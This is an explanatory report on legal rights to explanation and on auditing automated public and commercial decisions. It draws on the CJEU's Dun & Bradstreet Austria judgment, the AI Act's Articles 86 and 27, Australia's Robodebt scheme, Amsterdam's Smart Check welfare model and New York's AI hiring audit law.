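An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached that result, it said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

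The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to tell CK more, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The agency disclosed nothing further, but the city council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the agency had to tell her.

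In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people subject to a solely automated decision have "a genuine right to an explanation" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, concisely and intelligibly, so that they can understand which of their data it used. A general account of credit scoring is not enough, and an organisation cannot refuse to explain a decision because its system is complex. If the real score of the applicant, CK, differed from the one she received, the agency also had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

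Giving someone the formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Vienna court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the calculation. The CJEU did not adopt those requirements. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, could be sufficient.

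CK could use a counterfactual more easily than a formula, but she couldn't check it herself, and the agency's first explanation had apparently been false. Checking is therefore largely a job for authorities and courts. Under the judgment, a company that considers the information a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access when access would reveal a trade secret. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that withheld its factors and weights from OQ, could no longer decide by itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding them.

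Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. The CJEU gave its judgment more than five years after the 2019 ruling in CK's favour, and the case then still had to go back to Vienna.

The right also has a narrow scope. Many scholars doubt that the GDPR's rules on explanation are effective, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), partly because the rules cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Since the SCHUFA judgment, such decisions include a score that a lender relies on heavily, but not one that a caseworker seriously weighs against other evidence.

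### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of those mixed decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If that person asks, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

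Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that neither part concerns how the system processed the data. A lender might write that its model put an applicant in the riskiest tenth, and that a loan officer then read the file and refused the loan because repayments would have taken 45% of the applicant's income. That explanation could well satisfy Article 86 without revealing why the model gave such a poor score.

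*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, so it should matter most for decisions that a person takes with a system's help. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, which may know little about a model it has bought, so the paper proposes that providers supply standard information from which deployers can build their explanations. Other EU or national law can also restrict the right, which does not cover systems outside the Act's definition of AI.

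Lawyers and researchers disagree about when the Article 86 right to an explanation begins. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* argues that it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amending regulation did not postpone Article 86. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that in practice it follows the timetable for Annex III systems, which now starts on 2 December 2027. The first reading fits the article's starting date, but a right that depends on a system being "high-risk" may be hard to enforce before the high-risk rules apply. If the first reading is correct, people can request explanations about sixteen months before the Act requires anyone to keep the records needed to write them. It is safer for deployers to answer requests and keep those records now.

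In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, calls for explanations that enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Knowing the reason may not be enough if the person must also prove it wrong.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and recovered supposed overpayments from people who had received benefits. It compared the income they had reported with their annual income in tax office data. Where the figures did not match, it relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

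Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000 in total, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her earnings across all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 of income and received benefits she was not entitled to.

Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the public inquiry, explains that many people on benefits do not work standard full-time hours. He adds that students are especially likely to get a wrong result because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

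Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a student had to disprove a debt with payslips or bank records, and debts could go back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA. A caseworker could have asked her employers when she had worked. Someone who had lost the payslips could know exactly what was wrong with the calculation and still owe the money. An accurate explanation would not have solved this, because the problem was that the person challenging the debt had to produce the evidence.

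The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. In 2020 the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims and reduced to zero every debt based on averaging.

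In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. It also heard evidence from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

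People challenged these debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal struck down income averaging in many individual cases while the scheme was running. The agency kept using the method against everyone else. If it had treated the first few defeats as evidence about the method, it could have stopped years earlier.

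### How many errors appeals correct

Even a very fair appeals process corrects few errors if few people use it. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 2% of those claimants appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed. The office then puts 16 refusals right and leaves 984 in place. The table shows what would change this:

| | Appeals | Wrongful refusals put right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% appeal, 80% win | 20 | 16 |
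| 2% appeal, everyone wins | 20 | 20 |
| 10% appeal, 80% win | 100 | 80 |
| 2% appeal, 80% win, and the office reopens 300 cases with a fault that one appeal revealed | 20 | About 311 |

Better appeal decisions would help only four more people, while reopening similar cases would help almost 300. (The last figure is slightly below 316 because about five of the 300 would already have won their own appeals.)

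Appeal rates vary widely in American health insurance. KFF, a health policy organisation, found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance under Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans use. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed, so appeals changed just under 10% of all refusals. KFF also found that people with plans from the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims, and that insurers upheld 56% of the refusals appealed. These figures include decisions made without any AI.

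A success rate of 82% on appeal casts doubt on insurers' first decisions and suggests that some of the patients who gave up would have won. It does not mean that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and an insurer may reverse a correct decision after a doctor sends a missing document.

An appeal also takes time, records and some confidence in dealing with officials. A platform driver whose account is blocked loses income while preparing the case. Green's objection that appeals burden people whom a decision has already harmed therefore applies especially to those with the least money. An office can reduce the burden by putting a reply form in the refusal letter, accepting evidence it can check itself, and continuing payments until it decides the appeal.

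### Why reasons rarely reveal discrimination

The employer whose system selected women at a lower rate than men could truthfully write to each rejected woman that she had too little experience. She would not learn from the letter that the system had accepted men with the same experience. From a counterfactual explanation, she might learn that two more years of experience would have got her an interview, but not that a man needed only one.

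To suspect discrimination, an applicant has to compare herself with other applicants, whose files she has no general right to see. A group claim can pool some of that information and the cost of experts. It can also win a remedy for people who would never have sued alone. The Robodebt class action led to the cancellation of debts that had remained after individual tribunal victories, and the Dutch fine against Uber also began with a joint complaint.

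Equality bodies, the public organisations that promote equal treatment and assist victims of discrimination, can look for discriminatory patterns before any individual has found one. Their powers and budgets differ between countries, so some can investigate an employer while others can do little more than advise people who complain.

Under EU and UK equality law, a claimant must first present facts from which a court could conclude that discrimination occurred. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. In the hiring example, a selection ratio of 0.70 might be enough to require the employer to respond, though the employer might still be able to justify the gap. The ratio is hard for a claimant to get, however. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof for algorithmic discrimination. That would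 help people who cannot see inside a system, but unless courts still required some initial evidence, employers with fair systems would have to defend themselves against weak claims.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript of a hearing before members of both houses of the UK Parliament, discusses an algorithm that the Department for Work and Pensions used to find possible benefit fraud. The algorithm produced discriminatory outcomes, and a committee member said that the government had learned of this only because campaign groups challenged it. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, could not remember whether the algorithm was AI or a simple statistical model. That distinction would have mattered little to the people it flagged, so a duty to inform them is safer if it covers any automated scoring.

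### The UK committee and the government

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026, after ten evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. According to the report, people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and no single body coordinates AI regulation, which leaves gaps where people cannot get redress. The committee also objects that developers can pass liability on to deployers, which are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm.

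In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights considers that merely having a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, and it wants stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR. Its view of human involvement agrees with the Amsterdam ruling on Uber and with the experiments in which reviewers followed biased advice. Testimony from experts, companies and campaigners can establish that the law has gaps, but it is weaker evidence of how many people those gaps affect.

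The committee recommends an AI bill and a single regulator. Organisations whose systems significantly affect people would have to disclose that they use AI and give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). High-risk systems would need approval before use.

Narayan had defended the existing arrangements in February. People can sue or complain to the data protection regulator, and the 2025 law that loosened the rules on automated decisions kept safeguards such as the right to contest those decisions. Narayan conceded that much depends on enforcement. When a committee member asked how the government monitors these safeguards in practice, the minister could not say and promised a written answer. If a government does not know whether people can use their right to contest decisions,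 it has little basis for calling that right a robust protection.

The government's response was due by 14 November 2026. It had not appeared by 17 November, when campaigners and experts wrote to the prime minister urging action (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). In September, Narayan (2026) had told another committee by letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

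## Auditing and monitoring the whole arrangement

Even with a sound model, careful reviewers and a fair appeals office, an organisation can leave most wrong decisions in place. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. Reviewers catch 400 of these mistakes, 10% of the other 600 claimants appeal, and 80% of the appeals succeed. The organisation then corrects 448 refusals and leaves 552 standing. The appeals office would not notice, because it sees only the 60 people who appealed. To count all the uncorrected mistakes, someone has to follow cases from the first score to the final result.

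### Records

An organisation can do this only if it keeps the following for every decision:

| Record | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood on the day | Whether the facts were right |
| Model version and settings | Whether the same file would get the same result again |
| Recommendation, with any explanation shown | What the reviewer was responding to |
| Reviewer's action, reason and time spent | Whether anyone really reviewed the case |
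| Final result, including any appeal | Which errors survived every safeguard |

The system's recommendation and the reviewer's final decision need separate fields. If the software overwrites one with the other, nobody can calculate how often reviewers departed from the system. Reviewers should also give reasons for a sample of cases where they agreed with the system, so that overrides are not the only decisions that take extra work. The organisation can store data on traits such as sex where auditors can see it but reviewers cannot.

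The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many disputes. CK's dispute over a phone contract, for example, lasted more than five years. It is safer to keep records until the deadlines for appeals and legal claims have passed, as far as data protection law allows.

### Assessing the impact before use

An impact assessment is a written analysis of whom a system could harm and how. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes a voluntary four-part method. A team collects facts about the system, its setting and the people it may affect. It can then consult those people, assess each possible harm in detail, and plan how to prevent or remedy it. The team repeats the review as the system or its surroundings change.

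The team rates each harm on its scale (seriousness), scope (how many people it affects and for how long), reversibility and probability. A wrongly stopped childcare payment, for example, is serious for a poor family. A later payment restores the money, but not a job that a parent gave up for lack of childcare. Each organisation chooses how to combine the four ratings, so two offices with the same facts could reach different conclusions.

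HUDERIA's "zero questions" help a team decide whether to use AI at all. They cover whether existing methods would work better, whether the data are good enough, whether there are enough staff to manage the risks, and whether anyone might use the system beyond its purpose, as the Dutch tax administration did.

The AI Act makes a fundamental rights impact assessment compulsory for some deployers. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens job applicants does not have to do one. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe:

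- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the human oversight measures
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must send the results to the national supervisory authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. According to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's guide, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and the official template is still in development. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes key elements for such a template.

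HUDERIA gives more attention to whether AI is suitable and to the views of affected people, while Article 27 has legal force and requires the results to be sent to a regulator. A benefits office could use HUDERIA's questions to prepare its Article 27 assessment. But Article 27 requires only a description of human oversight, so the office could comply by writing that an official checks every refusal. Green goes further and demands evidence that such checks work. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) also criticises the AI Act for lacking clear red lines, even after a deployer has completed an assessment.

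### Assigning cases at random

The most reliable way to compare people alone, the system alone and the two together is to assign incoming cases to them at random. The three sets of cases should then be similar on average, so a difference in results too large to be explained by chance comes from how the decisions were made. Experts should re-examine a random sample from each set without knowing who or what made each decision. The sample has to include cases that nobody flagged so that the experts can find errors that everyone missed.

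Letting the system decide alone may be unlawful, as it was in the county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial. The organisation can instead run the system silently on files that people decide without its help, and record what it would have decided.

The number of people needed to detect a gap between two groups' selection rates, p₁ and p₂, is roughly:

people per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

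The figure 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (the significance level).

| Selection rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 14% | About 610 |
| 20% and 16% | About 1,450 |
| 20% and 18% | About 6,000 |

An organisation needs data on many more people to show that reviewers narrow a gap, because it has to estimate the gap with and without review. Suppose the system alone selects 20% of men and 16% of women, and reviewers raise the women's rate to 20%. Detecting this improvement takes about 3,000 men and 3,000 women with review and the same numbers without it, or 12,000 people in all. Few employers have that many applicants, so smaller employers will learn more from planted cases.

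### Planting errors

A planted case is an invented file with a known error in the system's recommendation. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the margin of uncertainty is:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

The true rate is therefore probably between 30% and 50%. With 400 planted errors, the margin would fall to about 5 percentage points.

A hundred errors are enough to show that reviewers miss many of them, but often too few to compare groups. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 errors that harm applicants with Dutch names and 30 of 100 that harm applicants with Turkish names, the difference could easily be due to chance.

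The test also needs invented files with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who overturned everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The errors should vary, for example a wrong income figure, an overlooked document or an unusual but valid claim. Staff should know that the organisation plants files, but not which ones. Someone must remove the files before they trigger a payment or distort the statistics.

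An office can test its appeals process in a similar way. A tester calls with a made-up complaint and records whether it reaches someone who could change the decision.

### Checking overrides by group

Planted files do not show how reviewers treat real applicants, so an organisation should also regularly compare override rates by group. Suppose that over three months a system recommends refusing 500 men and 500 women, and reviewers overturn the recommendation for 50 of the men and 30 of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 2% of the time.

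If reviewers overturn a larger share of the system's refusals for men than for women, they may be more lenient with men, or the system may wrongly refuse men more often. To find out, someone should re-examine a random sample of both sexes' files without seeing the system's recommendation or the final decision. If the system wrongly refused 10% of each group, the reviewers are probably failing to correct wrongful refusals of women.

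Frequent checks also produce false alarms. An office that makes 20 such comparisons every quarter at the 5% significance level can expect about one alarm each quarter even if nothing is wrong. The office should therefore respond to an alarm by examining the files more closely, and it should decide before launch what finding would make it suspend the system.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Until then a caseworker had read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records and sometimes visit applicants' homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and find more of the applications with real errors, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create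 Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, one official checked whether a flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. The city drew up instructions and training to counter automation bias.

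Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

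Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the last. The city decided to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Before the launch, the city ran the model on 11 months of applications, and experts re-examined those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

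To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and a high score, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. But the change also widened a gap the city had not checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

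In 2023 the city tried the corrected model for a few months on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended. The threshold was probably too low, because over half the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

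In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, which had also advised on the childcare benefits model.

The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The bias analysis may have been inconclusive because there were few applications. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of men and 18.3% of women, a relative difference of 22%, the gap would not be significant at the usual 5% level with 800 applicants of each sex. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,000 of each.

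The sources also disagree about whether the pilot included a comparison with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a person reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. The register supports Lighthouse Reports' account, because it describes officials checking applications after the model labelled them. If the city had left a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two directly.

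### Did the safeguards work?

The safeguards on Smart Check arguably worked. The city looked for bias before and during the pilot, and dropped the model within months when it could not rule out discrimination. The national tax administration had used its childcare benefits model for years without such tests. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve Smart Check.

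Critics considered the project unsound from the start. In March 2022, the city's Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for the city to end it. The council considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data this way when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some inputs, including age, but continued the project.

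Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, argued that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Bias is also harder to detect in these narrower groups because they are smaller. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

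Good evidence supports both readings. Monitoring alerted the city to a problem, but the tests before launch had been falsely reassuring, and real applicants faced the consequences. The council's objection was about whether the city should score applicants at all, which no bias test could settle. HUDERIA puts that question at the start of a project, whereas Amsterdam first presented its plan to the council about two years in.

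Stopping the model did not make the process fair either. The city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected, and by mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

The investigation by Lighthouse Reports also shows how outsiders can audit a system when data protection law prevents them from seeing personal records. The journalists wrote the tests, and the city ran them on its own data and returned only the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results or its original division of cases into training and testing sets.

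### Compulsory audits in New York

Amsterdam audited its model voluntarily. According to Langley, in *NYC Local Law 144*, New York City has since July 2023 required employers that screen candidates or staff with an automated tool to commission an annual independent bias audit. The auditor calculates selection ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

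Few employers appear to have published audits or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not use such tools. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters' involvement exempts it, and outsiders have no easy way to check.

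In December 2025 the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible city department examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

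Seven months before these findings, the UN Working Group had presented New York's law as a practice that others could extend to AI in general. Independent audits may still be a good idea, but the law was a weak example of how to enforce them. Even if properly enforced, this kind of audit would leave much unchecked, because it measures the tool's selection ratios, and reviewers can widen or narrow the gap between groups afterwards.

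### Technical standards

Providers can rely on the AI Act's delayed technical standards only once the European Commission has formally accepted them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, member states had approved the standard on quality management, which was due for publication that summer. Drafts on risk management and logging were open for public comment, and consultation on the bias standard was due in September.

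The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, will apparently also cover human oversight. Such a standard can help a provider design a screen or a stop button, but a benefits office still has to test whether its own reviewers catch errors.

### Buying a system

Many deployers buy their systems and can run these tests only if the supplier cooperates. The UN Working Group found that public buyers often lack the expertise and time to question suppliers' claims. It recommends that these buyers put human rights requirements into tenders, and that businesses with the same supplier negotiate together. In high-risk uses, it wants transparency about algorithms to take precedence over trade secrets. Chile already asks suppliers for fairness measures and bias analyses in its standard tender terms.

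A supplier's bias analysis cannot cover the buyer's reviewers or appeals. The contract should therefore let the buyer plant test cases, export the records of each decision and give outside auditors access. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model, so that the buyer can repeat its tests before the new version affects anyone.
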